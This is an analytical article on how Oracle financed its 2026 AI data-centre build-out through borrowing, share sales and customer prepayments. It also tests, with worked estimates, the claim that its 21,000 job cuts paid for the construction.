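| June to August 2026 | 28.5 | 18.0 | 7.4 |

Over the summer of 2026 Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity and more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI customers. Cloud infrastructure revenue was 121% higher than a year earlier. Remaining performance obligations rose to $664 billion, but grew much more slowly than in the other recent quarters that can be compared using the figures above.

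In June Hilary Maxson, Oracle's chief financial officer, told investors to expect a net cash outlay of $70 billion in fiscal 2027. According to 钛媒体's *甲骨文CFO：预计2027财年资本净支出为700亿美元，投资回报具备充分保障*, a Chinese report on the earnings call, she said this excludes another $20 billion to $25 billion in customer prepayments and timing differences. Adding the two gives total capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion, the range that appeared in press reports, so the two forecasts are consistent.

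Each forecast needs the matching figure from fiscal 2026:

| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 forecast | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital expenditure | 55.7 | 90 to 95 | 62% to 71% |
| Net cash outlay | 47.7 | 70 | 47% |

Setting $70 billion against $55.7 billion gives an increase of only 26%, which is too low on either measure.

First-quarter spending was about 26% of the net forecast but at least 30% of the total forecast, because customers prepaid $11.4 billion in those three months. To keep total spending within $95 billion, Oracle would have to average about $22 billion in each remaining quarter, well below its first-quarter rate. Further large prepayments could push total capital expenditure above the forecast range without raising the net figure.

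At Oracle's investor day in Las Vegas on 28 October 2026, management said it expected capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and ease in fiscal 2029, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a Chinese news-agency report. In its annual report in June, Oracle had predicted only that the upward trend would continue in fiscal 2027 and the following years. Maxson also expected Oracle to add seven gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years and to have more than ten in total by the end of fiscal 2028. To add all seven by then, Oracle would need roughly one gigawatt a quarter, somewhat more than the 850 megawatts it added in the summer.

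Oracle (2026) said in its investor-day release that the construction is meant to support revenue of at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030, more than three times the fiscal 2026 figure. 财联社 noted that Oracle had set the same revenue target in October 2025. But over the intervening year, Oracle raised its fiscal 2026 capital expenditure forecast by $15 billion and then exceeded it, so spending may not peak in 2027 and 2028 as expected.

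## How Oracle paid for the data centres

Oracle's operations produced $32.0 billion of cash in fiscal 2026, enough to cover 57% of its capital expenditure. The cash flow statement in Oracle's annual report shows where the rest came from:

| Cash in | $ million | Cash out | $ million |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Notes and other borrowings | 46,093 | Capital expenditure | 55,663 |
| Operations | 31,977 | Borrowings repaid | 6,942 |
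| Investments sold | 5,848 | Dividends | 5,787 |
| Preferred stock | 4,954 | Commercial paper repaid, net | 2,285 |
| Short-term financing for equipment, net | 3,345 | Investments bought and acquisitions | 2,039 |
| Common stock, mainly to employees | 1,449 | Share buybacks, tax on staff shares and other | 543 |
| Exchange-rate effect | 96 | Added to cash | 20,503 |
| Total | 93,762 | Total | 93,762 |

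Notes are bonds, through which investors lend Oracle money for a set number of years at a stated rate of interest. Commercial paper is a similar loan for a much shorter period. The preferred stock pays a dividend of 6.5% a year and must later convert into ordinary shares, so it brings in cash without adding to Oracle's borrowings. Most of the money from investments came from selling Oracle's stake in the chip designer Ampere, a sale Oracle cannot repeat.

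The job cuts have no row of their own, because pay and severance both fall within the figure for operations.

Oracle borrowed far more than it needed for the year's data-centre spending. Borrowing brought in $36.9 billion after repayments, and Oracle ended the year with $20.5 billion more cash than it started with. It could have borrowed about $16 billion and kept its cash steady. The extra cash was available for fiscal 2027, when Oracle planned to spend even more. Oracle also kept paying its dividend, which cost more than the preferred stock raised and more than four times the cash it paid for restructuring.

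### Free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion

Oracle's free cash flow fell from $11.8 billion in fiscal 2024 to minus $0.4 billion in fiscal 2025 and minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, annual operating cash flow rose by $13.3 billion, but annual capital expenditure rose by $48.8 billion.

A company can have negative free cash flow without running out of money. The invented firm described earlier had free cash flow of minus $40,000 in the year it bought a $120,000 server. If its sales and running costs stay the same the next year and it buys no equipment, it will take in $500,000, pay $400,000 in running costs and pay the last $10,000 of severance. Its free cash flow will be $90,000, more than double the earlier shortfall.

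The firm would be in trouble if it had borrowed the $40,000 and then lost its main customer. If sales fell to $380,000 while costs stayed at $400,000, it would lose $20,000 before repaying any of the loan, and lenders would be unlikely to lend it more. A negative figure becomes dangerous when the new assets don't earn enough, or don't earn it before the loans fall due.

Oracle was not close to that point in May 2026. It held $31.9 billion of cash and marketable securities, had an unused $10 billion credit line, and had to repay $7.2 billion of borrowings within a year. Its operating income was about 4.5 times its interest expense. Oracle told investors that its cash, operations and available financing would be enough for at least the next twelve months.

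But Oracle depended on outside money to keep building. In another year like fiscal 2026, it would have negative free cash flow of about $24 billion, pay about $6 billion in dividends and have to repay the $7.2 billion. That comes to roughly $37 billion, so without new financing or slower construction, its cash and securities would last about ten months.

Other large cloud companies are also spending more than they earn. In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings expected negative free cash flow across the six largest, including Oracle, in 2026 and 2027. Oracle differs from the others in how much it already owed.

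### Prepaid and customer-supplied chips

Oracle's operating cash flow for fiscal 2026 includes the $4.6 billion that customers prepaid in the final quarter. Without these prepayments, operating cash flow would have grown 32% instead of 54%, and free cash flow would have been minus $28.3 billion.

A prepayment of this kind works much like a loan from the customer. Oracle receives cash now, repays it in computing services over the life of the contract, and records interest. But Oracle classes the cash as operating, whereas it classes a bank loan as financing. Free cash flow is therefore higher in the year of the prepayment and lower later, when Oracle provides services that the customer has already paid for.

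Suppose a contract requires $600 million of chips. The effect on Oracle's cash in the year of purchase depends on who pays for them:

| Millions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Oracle borrows to buy the chips | 0 | 600 | −600 |
| The customer prepays and Oracle buys them | +600 | 600 | 0 |
| The customer buys and supplies them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

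Oracle has to raise $600 million only in the first case. When a customer has paid for the chips, Oracle presumably earns less later, because the customer has less left to pay for.

In June, Oracle said that the $75 billion of prepaid and customer-supplied hardware "substantially reduces" the capital it must raise. That is more than the $48 billion of debt and equity it raised in fiscal 2026. Customers had prepaid about $16 billion of the $75 billion by the end of August, assuming all their large prepayments were for such hardware. The rest consists of later prepayments and chips that customers supply themselves. Oracle must still fund rent, power and much of the other equipment.

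The quarterly figures show how much difference the prepayments have made:

| Billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Customer prepayments | Free cash flow without them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| June to August 2025 | 8.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| September to November 2025 | 2.1 | −10.0 | 0 | −10.0 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 7.2 | −11.5 | 0 | −11.5 |
| March to May 2026 | 14.6 | −1.9 | 4.6 | −6.5 |
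| June to August 2026 | 23.1 | −5.4 | 11.4 | −16.8 |

Oracle would probably not have bought all of those chips without its customers' money, so the last column overstates the shortfall. Even so, all of the improvement in free cash flow between the winter and the summer of 2026 came from prepayments.

### Debt and interest

Oracle owed $129.5 billion on notes and other borrowings at the end of May 2026, up from $92.6 billion a year earlier. That excludes its lease commitments, including the $260 billion for leases that have not begun.

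Interest expense rose by 29% to $4.6 billion, while borrowings rose by 40%, mostly because Oracle took out the new loans during the year and paid interest on them for only part of it. Interest expense for June to August 2026 was $1.4 billion, 55% more than a year earlier. At that rate, it would total $5.7 billion over four quarters.

Lenders often compare a company's debt with its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). Oracle's operating income of $20.6 billion, plus $7.6 billion of depreciation and $1.7 billion of amortisation (the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents), gives EBITDA of $29.9 billion. Its borrowings were 4.3 times that. In an August Reuters article, *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, Ranganathan gave the same ratio and reported ratios below 1 for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.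 A ratio above 4 suggests financial strain, although analysts calculate it in different ways.

### The ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade companies on how likely they are to repay their debts. Grades of BBB- and above are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. The distinction affects the cost of borrowing because some investors have rules against holding junk bonds.

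S&P lowered Oracle from BBB to BBB-, the lowest rating above junk, on 9 July 2026. According to PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026), the agency said it had "underestimated the scale of the investments" needed. It had expected Oracle to spend $60 billion on capital assets in fiscal 2027, but Oracle forecast $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P therefore raised its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit for that year from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion, even after counting customer prepayments.

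S&P was also concerned about Oracle's growing reliance on cloud infrastructure. It expected that business to grow from 27% of revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60% by fiscal 2028, displacing steadier income from business software. It estimated that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted future revenue. S&P thought Oracle would fare worse than its rivals in a downturn, because they have more money in reserve and can use more of their computing power themselves.

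S&P's analyst Andrew Chang told Ranganathan that Oracle's debt ratio was 3.6 in May and would peak at 4.4 over the following two fiscal years. PPC Land wrote that S&P adds the $260 billion of future leases to Oracle's debt, but the ratio can't include the full amount, because it would then be about 13. S&P could lower the rating again if it expected the ratio to stay above 4.5, which leaves little room for a delayed data centre or a late payment. It could also do so if it no longer thought Oracle would have positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029.

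S&P looked favourably on the prepayments and on Oracle's sale of shares as well as bonds. It set a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect to change the rating soon.

The two other main agencies rate Oracle one step higher. Moody's warned in February that the debt ratio could temporarily approach 5. On 2 November it confirmed its Baa2 rating, equivalent to BBB, but kept a negative outlook, as Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reported. Fitch said in February that it might act if the ratio stayed above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included. Each agency adjusts debt and earnings differently, so S&P's figure of 3.6 doesn't show whether Oracle has crossed Fitch's limit.

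A downgrade to junk would raise costs on more than Oracle's own bonds. Ranganathan reported that the terms of $14 billion of debt for a data-centre campus in Michigan and the interest on Oracle's $10 billion credit line are linked to Oracle's credit rating.

In the Fortune commentary *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) argued that S&P had been too lenient. The case for S&P's view is that Oracle's deficit comes from construction it can partly slow, and that its older business remains very profitable. The case against is that Oracle will still owe much of the new debt and rent even if the AI revenue does not arrive.

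### Raising $40 billion in fiscal 2027

In June Oracle said it expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027. Half would come from an at-the-market programme, in which a company gradually sells new shares on the stock exchange at the going price. Oracle did not expect to issue more debt in calendar year 2026, and had told investors the same in February.

Oracle had sold all $20 billion of the shares by the end of August. It also repaid $4.2 billion of debt over the summer, which reduced its borrowings to $125.3 billion. In its September results, Oracle reported revenue up 30% and operating cash flow of $23.1 billion, nearly three times the figure for the same quarter of 2025. Without the prepayments, operating cash flow would have risen by 44%. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts that quarter and said they did not increase the amount of capital it planned to raise.

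On 28 October Oracle set a limit of $20 billion on new financing from the capital markets during fiscal 2027 to 2030. The limit excludes borrowing to replace old debt and the $20 billion of shares Oracle had already sold. Five days later, Oracle announced a sale of shares and notes that would use up the whole amount. The sale consisted of $10 billion of notes and $10 billion of shares at $116 each, 11% below the last closing price before the announcement (EconoTimes, *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes*, 2026).

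The two share sales and the notes add up to $40 billion, the amount Oracle forecast in June. But the notes went against its statement that it expected to issue no more debt in 2026, and they were expensive. The due dates of Oracle's fiscal 2026 notes point to one sale in about September 2025 and another in early 2026, which makes it possible to compare three sets of interest rates:

| Approximate length of loan | September 2025 | Early 2026 | November 2026 |
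|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 years | none | 4.55% | 7.00% |
| 5 years | 4.45% | 4.95% | 7.45% |
| 7 years | 4.80% | 5.35% | 7.85% |
| 10 years | 5.20% | 5.70% | 8.00% |
| 20 years | 5.875% | 6.55% | 8.65% |

Interest on the November notes comes to about $780 million a year. It would have been about $540 million at the rates of early 2026. Changes in market interest rates may explain part of the rise, but other technology companies were borrowing far more cheaply. In August, Ranganathan put the yields on Oracle's bonds at 7% to 8%, compared with 2.5% to 3.5% for Alphabet's and Amazon's.

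Whether Oracle can stay within its limit depends mostly on fiscal 2028. Oracle had $37 billion of cash and securities at the end of August, and the November sales should have brought in about $20 billion. If S&P's forecast of a $42 billion deficit for fiscal 2027 is right, Oracle will use about another $37 billion by May 2027, plus almost $5 billion for dividends. That would leave it with about $16 billion if it replaces any debt that falls due. Oracle expects capital expenditure to stay near its peak in fiscal 2028, so it would need much higher operating cash flow that year or more money from customers and suppliers. S&P assumed in July that Oracle would raise more capital over the next two to three years, and that it would sell more shares if its rating came under pressure.

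### Investors' reactions and Oracle's reply

Oracle's shares fell 8.9% in after-hours trading on the day of its June results, when it forecast up to $95 billion of capital expenditure, according to Outlook Business' *Oracle forecasts $95 bn in capex for FY27*. By early August they had halved since June, to $129. They closed at $130.67 on 30 October, and buyers in the November share sale paid $116. On 25 November, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Investors Who Bought The November Share Offering Are Now Underwater* (Prior, 2026) put the price about 6% lower, at roughly $109, which left those buyers with a loss.

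Hess (2026), in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds as concerns grow*, interpreted the fall after the November announcement as a sign of unease about cloud companies borrowing before their expected AI revenue arrives. The new shares also reduced each existing shareholder's stake by roughly 3%. The timing can't have helped, since investors had only just heard about the limit.

Lenders' fears are easiest to see in the price of credit default swaps, which insure bondholders against default. In August, insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost 2.15% of the insured amount per year, the highest in 18 years, compared with about 0.8% for its peers. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, put the cost at about 3% on 12 November, up from under 0.6% a year earlier.

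At a price of 3% a year, an insurer would break even if the yearly chance of default were about 5%. This uses the common assumption that bondholders would recover 40% of their money in a default, so the insurer would lose 60%. The market's actual estimate of that chance is probably lower, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk.

Dubitsky, one of Oracle's harshest critics, argues that the company's credit rating should be six steps lower. He calculates that Oracle's debt is 9.3 times its earnings, more than double the ratio based on its reported borrowings. He also cites reports that an $18 billion loan for a data centre in New Mexico was trading at 90 cents on the dollar, which suggests its holders doubted they would get all their money back or wanted a much higher return.

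Other lenders focus on the length of Oracle's commitments. Chang described the gap between leases of 15 to 19 years and customer contracts of up to five years as an "absolutely key risk". David Gonzales of Moody's pointed out that Oracle can't sell a rented data centre or pledge it as security for a loan. Brad Briner, the state treasurer of North Carolina, noted that bondholders share in the losses if a bold plan fails but gain little if it succeeds. That may explain why most share analysts surveyed by the data company LSEG in August still recommended buying the stock.

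Some credit specialists also took a positive view of Oracle. The research firm CreditSights upgraded its recommendation on Oracle's debt in the spring, citing favourable developments and attractive returns. However, its *Oracle April 2026 Forecasts* (2026) also described OpenAI as a "binary risk". Oracle's bonds had fallen by August, so investors who followed CreditSights' advice probably lost money at first. David Brown of the investment firm Neuberger, which holds Oracle's bonds, called Oracle's balance sheet the most strained in the sector but believed that management would protect its credit rating.

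Oracle's management has repeatedly said it is committed to an investment-grade rating. It describes the $638 billion of contracted revenue as the expected return on its spending, and says that customers' chips and prepayments reduce the amount it needs to raise. In February, Oracle promised to raise half of that year's funding from shares, and it has broadly kept to this balance since. From February to November 2026 it sold about $35 billion of shares, including the preferred stock, and about $35 billion of notes. Oracle's willingness to dilute its shareholders this much shows that it takes its lenders' concerns seriously.

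Some bondholders have sued Oracle, alleging that it hid the risk of its dependence on OpenAI. On 3 December, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* that a Manhattan judge had refused to dismiss the case. The ruling allows the bondholders to seek evidence from Oracle, though it does not establish that their allegation is true. Oracle may have to reveal a figure it has never disclosed.

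## The claim that pay was traded for data centres, and the size of the saving

The claim originated with the investment bank TD Cowen, before the main round of layoffs. On 2 February 2026 Capacity (2026), a data-centre trade publication, described a TD Cowen research note suggesting that Oracle might cut up to 30,000 jobs to fund its AI building programme. TD Cowen estimated that Oracle's contract with OpenAI could require $156 billion of capital spending, and that the layoffs could free $8 billion to $10 billion of cash. It also suggested that Oracle could sell Cerner, its medical-records business.

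The idea reached the general press in March. Ford's *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch* (Bloomberg, 2026) described the planned cuts as part of Oracle's effort to manage its cash during a huge expansion of data centres. FOX 4's *Oracle expected to slash thousands of jobs* repeated that report and added that, according to TD Cowen, several American banks had scaled back their financing of Oracle's data centres. BenefitsPRO (2026), which covers employee benefits, used the heading "Trading people for infrastructure?" but attributed its account of the cuts' purpose to TD Cowen's note. It also noted that Oracle's executives had neither confirmed nor denied any layoffs on that month's earnings call.

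Other reports were less careful. IBTimes UK wrote that the money "would go directly toward building AI-focused data centres". In June The Next Web wrote that Oracle was channelling the $8 billion to $10 billion "directly into AI data centre construction", but cited no new calculation. The figure was TD Cowen's estimate, made four months earlier, of what Oracle might save from cuts it had not yet announced. Readers could mistake it for money that Oracle was already spending.

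### The funding reading and the replacement reading

Many of the same articles also gave another explanation, that Oracle needed fewer people because AI tools now did part of their work. Ford reported that some of the cuts would fall on roles that Oracle expected to need less because of AI. Hale (2026) put this explanation in the headline of a TechRadar article, *Oracle says AI strategy partly responsible for 21,000 redundancies*. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) gave both explanations. It called the job cuts and the data-centre spending a trade-off, and described Oracle's annual report as the frankest admission so far that AI was replacing jobs.

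One view is that Oracle cut jobs to free money for data centres (the funding reading). Another is that it cut them because AI tools do some of the work (the replacement reading). "AI" in the funding reading means computing power that Oracle rents to customers, while in the replacement reading it means software that Oracle's own employees use. Either reason for cutting jobs can apply without the other. A shipping company could dismiss office staff to pay for new ships without automating any office work, and a law firm could replace typists with transcription software without building anything.

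Oracle may have cut jobs both because it was short of cash and because AI tools had made them unnecessary. Managers who need to save money may well look first at teams that AI tools have made more productive, and Oracle told investors in March that AI code generation let it build more software "with fewer people". If Oracle cut the jobs only because it was short of cash, it would otherwise have kept those employees, and some of their work may now go undone. If AI tools had made the jobs unnecessary, Oracle would have cut them even with plenty of cash, and the remaining staff should be able to keep up.

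Oracle's data centres mostly serve customers who have signed contracts for the computing power, so the $55.7 billion is not the cost of automating Oracle's own staff. Dividing it by 21,000 jobs gives about $2.7 million per job, but that figure is not meaningful. Oracle does run its own business on some of the same infrastructure, though its annual report does not give the cost. The report does include one clue about computing for Oracle's programmers, which is that Oracle spent $132 million more on computer equipment within research and development in fiscal 2026. Even if that whole increase went on AI tools, it would be about 2% of the $5.7 billion rise in infrastructure expenses at the cloud and software business.

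The funding reading depends on four premises:

1. Oracle's pay bill falls substantially.
2. The saving is large enough to matter to the amount of money Oracle needs.
3. The money goes into data centres rather than into dividends, new hiring or something else.
4. Oracle would have cut fewer jobs if it had not needed the money.

The size of the saving can't prove that Oracle traded pay for data centres, because a company could give even a large saving to shareholders, or spend it on construction after making cuts it would have made anyway. A very small saving, though, would be enough to disprove the claim.

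### What happened to the pay bill

The best guide to Oracle's pay bill is a group of four expense lines that consist largely of staff costs. Oracle reported these totals:

| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales and marketing | 8,651 | 8,331 | −320 |
| Services | 4,576 | 4,556 | −20 |
| Research and development | 9,860 | 10,272 | +412 |
| General and administrative | 1,602 | 1,618 | +16 |
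| Total | 24,689 | 24,777 | +88 |

The total rose slightly in a year when the workforce shrank by 13%. Only sales and marketing fell by much, and Oracle attributes that mainly to lower employee costs. In research and development, employee costs rose by $234 million. Most of the increase came from shares granted to staff, which count as an expense but, unlike wages, do not use cash. In the services business, employee costs fell by $54 million, while payments to outside contractors rose by $37 million. Some work may have moved from employees to contractors, but services revenue also grew by 10%, so Oracle may just have had more work to do.

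Job cuts made late in a financial year barely reduce that year's expenses. If 10,000 employees, each costing $180,000 a year, all left on 31 March, Oracle would save $1.8 billion a year, but only $300 million in the two months before its financial year ends on 31 May. Oracle may save nothing before June on an employee with a long notice period. Meanwhile, pay rises and new recruits add to costs throughout the year.

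The quarterly accounts show the change more clearly. This table compares each quarter's total for the same four lines with the total for the same quarter a year earlier. The winter figures are the full-year totals minus the other three quarters.

| Millions of dollars | Year before | Latest year | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June to August 2025 | 5,847 | 6,029 | +182 |
| September to November 2025 | 6,215 | 6,288 | +73 |
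| December 2025 to February 2026 | 6,055 | 6,180 | +125 |
| March to May 2026 | 6,572 | 6,280 | −292 |
| June to August 2026 | 6,029 | 5,640 | −389 |

Costs kept rising for months after the layoffs of August and September 2025, then fell in both quarters after the March round began. Comparing each quarter with the one before it would exaggerate the fall. The four cost lines dropped by $640 million between the spring and summer quarters of 2026, but they had dropped by $543 million between the same quarters of 2025, probably because sales commissions peak in the spring.

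Sales and marketing accounts for $252 million of the $389 million fall in the summer of 2026, research and development for $90 million and services for $47 million. General and administrative costs did not change. Stock pay rose slightly, according to figures in Oracle's September release (Oracle, 2026). Without it, the four cost lines fell by $415 million, or 8%, which is about $1.7 billion at an annual rate. Oracle's pay bill has therefore fallen, but by a smaller percentage than its headcount.

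Management said that lower operating costs and efficiency actions had offset the cost of opening new data centres and kept the adjusted operating margin at 42%, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of the September earnings call. Revenue growth helped the margin much more than the cuts did. The four cost lines fell from 40.4% of revenue to 29.2% in a year, and would still have fallen to 31.2% if Oracle had spent the same amount on them as in the summer of 2025.

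### An estimate of $3.8 billion a year

The fall in the four lines does not capture the whole saving. It leaves out 26,000 cloud and software employees and 2,000 hardware employees, because the expense lines that contain their pay also contain data-centre and product costs. Pay rises for the staff who stayed also hide part of the saving. Another method is to work out what an average employee costs and multiply by the fall in headcount. The annual report gives the necessary figures for fiscal 2026:

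| | Cost without stock pay, $ million | Staff at 31 May 2026 | Cost per employee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales and marketing | 7,572 | 25,000 | $303,000 |
| Services | 4,346 | 34,000 | $128,000 |
| Research and development | 7,467 | 43,000 | $174,000 |
| General and administrative | 1,230 | 11,000 | $112,000 |
| All four | 20,615 | 113,000 | $182,000 |

At $182,000 each, 21,000 jobs cost about $3.8 billion a year. This estimate uses the net fall in headcount rather than the number of dismissals because new recruits add to the pay bill and unreplaced resignations reduce it. Ford reported a hiring freeze in the cloud division, which would save money without adding to the restructuring charge.

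The calculation makes several simplifications, and they do not all err in the same direction:

| Simplification | Effect on the $3.8 billion |
|---|---|
| It treats all costs in the four lines as pay, although they include advertising, travel, contractors and computers | Too high |
| It divides a year's costs by the staff left at the end, when Oracle had employed more people for most of the year | Too high, by about $0.3 billion |
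| It ignores the extra tax on higher profits | Too high, by up to about $0.8 billion |
| It leaves out stock pay | About right for cash, but about $0.8 billion too low for expenses |
| It leaves out job cuts after May 2026 | Too low for later years |
| It assumes that lost jobs cost as much as the average remaining job | Could be either |
| It assumes that cloud, software and hardware staff cost as much as the rest | Could be either |

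The estimated saving could depend most on which jobs were lost. The same method would give $2.7 billion if all 21,000 had been in services, and $6.4 billion if all had been in sales and marketing. The second figure is especially unreliable because Oracle's advertising budget does not fall automatically when a salesperson leaves. The saving also depends on where the jobs were, since many of Oracle's employees outside the United States presumably work in countries with much lower pay.

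SmarterArticles' *Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026) arrived at a lower figure, about $2 billion a year, by multiplying 21,000 by $94,740, the total pay of Oracle's median employee. It described this as a crude illustration. The median is a poor basis for a total when some people earn far more than others. If five employees earn $30,000, $60,000, $95,000, $180,000 and $385,000, the median is the middle figure, $95,000. Five times that is $475,000, but dismissing all five would save $750,000. Median pay also leaves out costs such as the employer's payroll taxes.

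Even so, the summer's accounts suggest that $3.8 billion is a high estimate. The four lines cover about 80% of Oracle's staff, so if savings from the other 20% were proportionate, the $1.7 billion yearly fall would become about $2.1 billion for the whole company. That understates the effect of the cuts, because costs would presumably have risen without them. Assuming a 3% rise, the saving comes to about $2.8 billion. It could be higher still if some dismissed employees were working out their notice that summer. These figures are consistent with a saving of between $2 billion and $4 billion a year.

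### TD Cowen's $8 billion to $10 billion

TD Cowen's estimate is more than twice $3.8 billion, and the number of jobs explains only part of the difference. Cutting 30,000 jobs, the top of the bank's range, would save only $5.5 billion a year at $182,000 each. To save $8 billion at that average, Oracle would have to cut about 44,000 jobs, nearly a third of the staff it had left in May 2026.

Saving $8 billion to $10 billion by cutting 30,000 jobs would require an average saving of $267,000 to $333,000 per job. Some American engineers and salespeople cost that much, but Oracle's average is well below it, at $219,000 even with stock pay included. TD Cowen may have assumed that the cuts would fall on expensive staff, or counted other savings, such as spending on contractors and offices.

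The difference may also come from the period the estimate covers. The Next Web described the $8 billion to $10 billion as annual cash flow, whereas Capacity, BenefitsPRO and IBTimes UK gave no period. Over two years, cutting 21,000 jobs at $182,000 each would save $7.7 billion and cutting 30,000 would save $10.9 billion, so a two-year total would fit TD Cowen's range quite well. The estimate is too high for a yearly saving from the cuts Oracle had made by May.

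Later cuts under the enlarged $2.8 billion restructuring plan will narrow the gap. Oracle reported only $94 million of restructuring and other expenses for the summer in its September release, well below the roughly $300 million implied by Moneycontrol Hindi's running total. On Oracle's figure, about $900 million of the plan was still to be recorded. If the fiscal 2026 ratio of about $86,000 per job held for the full $2.8 billion, the workforce would shrink by about 33,000 in all, saving about $6 billion a year. The ratio is rough, and Oracle could hire more people in the meantime.

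### The saving compared with the cost of building

Each estimate of the yearly saving can be set against Oracle's capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 and against its cash shortfall of $23.7 billion:

| Estimate | Yearly saving | Share of capital expenditure | Share of cash shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SmarterArticles, from median pay | $2.0 billion | 4% | 8% |
| Average cost per employee | $3.8 billion | 7% | 16% |
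| TD Cowen, lower end | $8 billion | 14% | 34% |
| TD Cowen, upper end | $10 billion | 18% | 42% |

Comparing the saving with the shortfall is fairer, because the claim that pay savings funded the data centres concerns the part of the spending that Oracle's operations did not cover. A saving equal to 16% of the shortfall would help, but lenders, shareholders or customers would still have to provide the other 84%.

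These percentages describe a full year of savings, which Oracle did not receive in fiscal 2026. The four expense lines rose slightly that year, and Oracle paid $1.34 billion in cash under its restructuring plans, so the cuts can have paid for little, if any, of the $55.7 billion. The benefit was still small in the summer of 2026. SmarterArticles, citing Oracle's quarterly report, says Oracle paid $324 million under the 2026 plan between June and August, most of the $415 million by which the four lines had fallen.

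The funding need will be larger by the time the saving arrives in full. The estimated annual saving of $3.8 billion is only 9% of the cash deficit that S&P forecast for fiscal 2027. Oracle also had bigger sources of money. Customers prepaid $11.4 billion in the summer of 2026 alone, about three times the estimated annual saving, and suspending the $5.8 billion dividend would have freed about 50% more money than the job cuts.

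SmarterArticles concluded that customers, new shareholders and bondholders were paying for the data centres, with workers "a distant fourth in dollar terms". It also argued that the saving is a poor measure of what the dismissed employees lose. According to press reports, Oracle's American severance ranges from four to 26 weeks' salary, and employees forfeit shares they have been promised but do not yet own. The article cites research by the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, who found that American men dismissed in mass layoffs lost an average of 1.4 years of earnings, even when unemployment was low. Their study ended in 2008 and did not focus on technology workers, so it is only a rough guide to Oracle. But workers' losses can exceed their severance, and an employer's accounts do not include those losses.

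### Borrowing against the saving

The comparisons so far are somewhat unfair to the claim that Oracle traded pay for data centres, because Oracle pays for a server once but saves a salary every year. The same problem affects the two figures TD Cowen gave in February, since the $156 billion for OpenAI's contract is a total over several years. IBTimes UK gives the contract's length as five years, and over that period savings of $3.8 billion a year would add up to $19 billion, or 12% of the $156 billion.

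A company can also borrow against a saving that recurs. If a loan charges interest at a yearly rate *r*, a saving of *S* a year covers the interest on *S* ÷ *r*. The fixed-rate notes that Oracle sold in February 2026 carry an average rate of about 5.8%, weighted by the size of each issue:

$3.8 billion ÷ 0.058 ≈ $65 billion

On this calculation, the savings from the job cuts could cover the yearly interest on borrowing more than Oracle's entire capital expenditure in fiscal 2026. This is the strongest form of the claim that the saving matters. It requires the saved pay to cover only the interest on the money Oracle borrows to buy servers, not the price of the servers.

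However, the $65 billion figure assumes that Oracle never repays the loan. Oracle would have to replace each loan with another when it fell due, while the servers last about six years. If Oracle repaid the money in equal yearly instalments, $3.8 billion a year would support a loan of about $28 billion over ten years, or about $19 billion over six. The interest rate has also risen. Oracle's November notes carry an average rate of about 7.8%. At that rate, the saving would cover the interest on $49 billion, again without repayment.

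Lenders would also object long before Oracle borrowed $65 billion against the saving. That sum is 17 times the yearly saving of $3.8 billion, whereas Oracle's borrowings in May 2026 were 4.3 times its EBITDA. With $3.8 billion of extra earnings, Oracle could borrow about $16 billion more and keep the ratio at 4.3, or borrow nothing more and let it fall to about 3.8. Oracle is rated one step above junk, and a change of that size in the ratio could affect its rating, so the saving may matter more to lenders than its share of capital expenditure, 7%, suggests.

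The latest quarter offers some support for this view. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, the four staff-heavy lines fell by $415 million excluding stock pay, equal to about four-fifths of the $505 million rise in Oracle's interest expense. SmarterArticles had cited that rise to show how little the company had saved on staff. Job cuts on this scale can't pay for the data centres themselves, but they can cover a good part of the interest on the debt. Depreciation rose by $1.8 billion over the same period, more than four times as much as Oracle saved.

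## Why Oracle cut the jobs

The size of the saving does not show why Oracle cut the jobs. Showing that Oracle cut them to fund data centres also requires evidence that the saved money went into data centres, and that Oracle would have cut fewer jobs if it had not been building data centres. Oracle's fullest explanations for the cuts are in its annual report.

### Three passages in the annual report

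Oracle reuses much of the wording of its annual reports from year to year, so a statement that looks like a new admission may have appeared before. Comparing the fiscal 2026 report with the previous year's shows which statements are new.

The passage that attracted most attention is a risk factor, one of the warnings that listed companies must give investors. Oracle (2025) wrote in its fiscal 2025 report that it adjusts its workforce from time to time because of changes in management, products and strategy, performance issues, acquisitions and other considerations. In the 2026 report, Oracle kept that list and added that its use of AI technologies across its operations has "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce".

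Oracle put the new sentence about AI adoption after the older causes, introduced it with "in addition", and gave no number of jobs. The reductions could also include vacancies that Oracle chose not to fill. The Next Web's summary, that Oracle cited AI adoption as "the cause" of the job losses, is therefore too strong.

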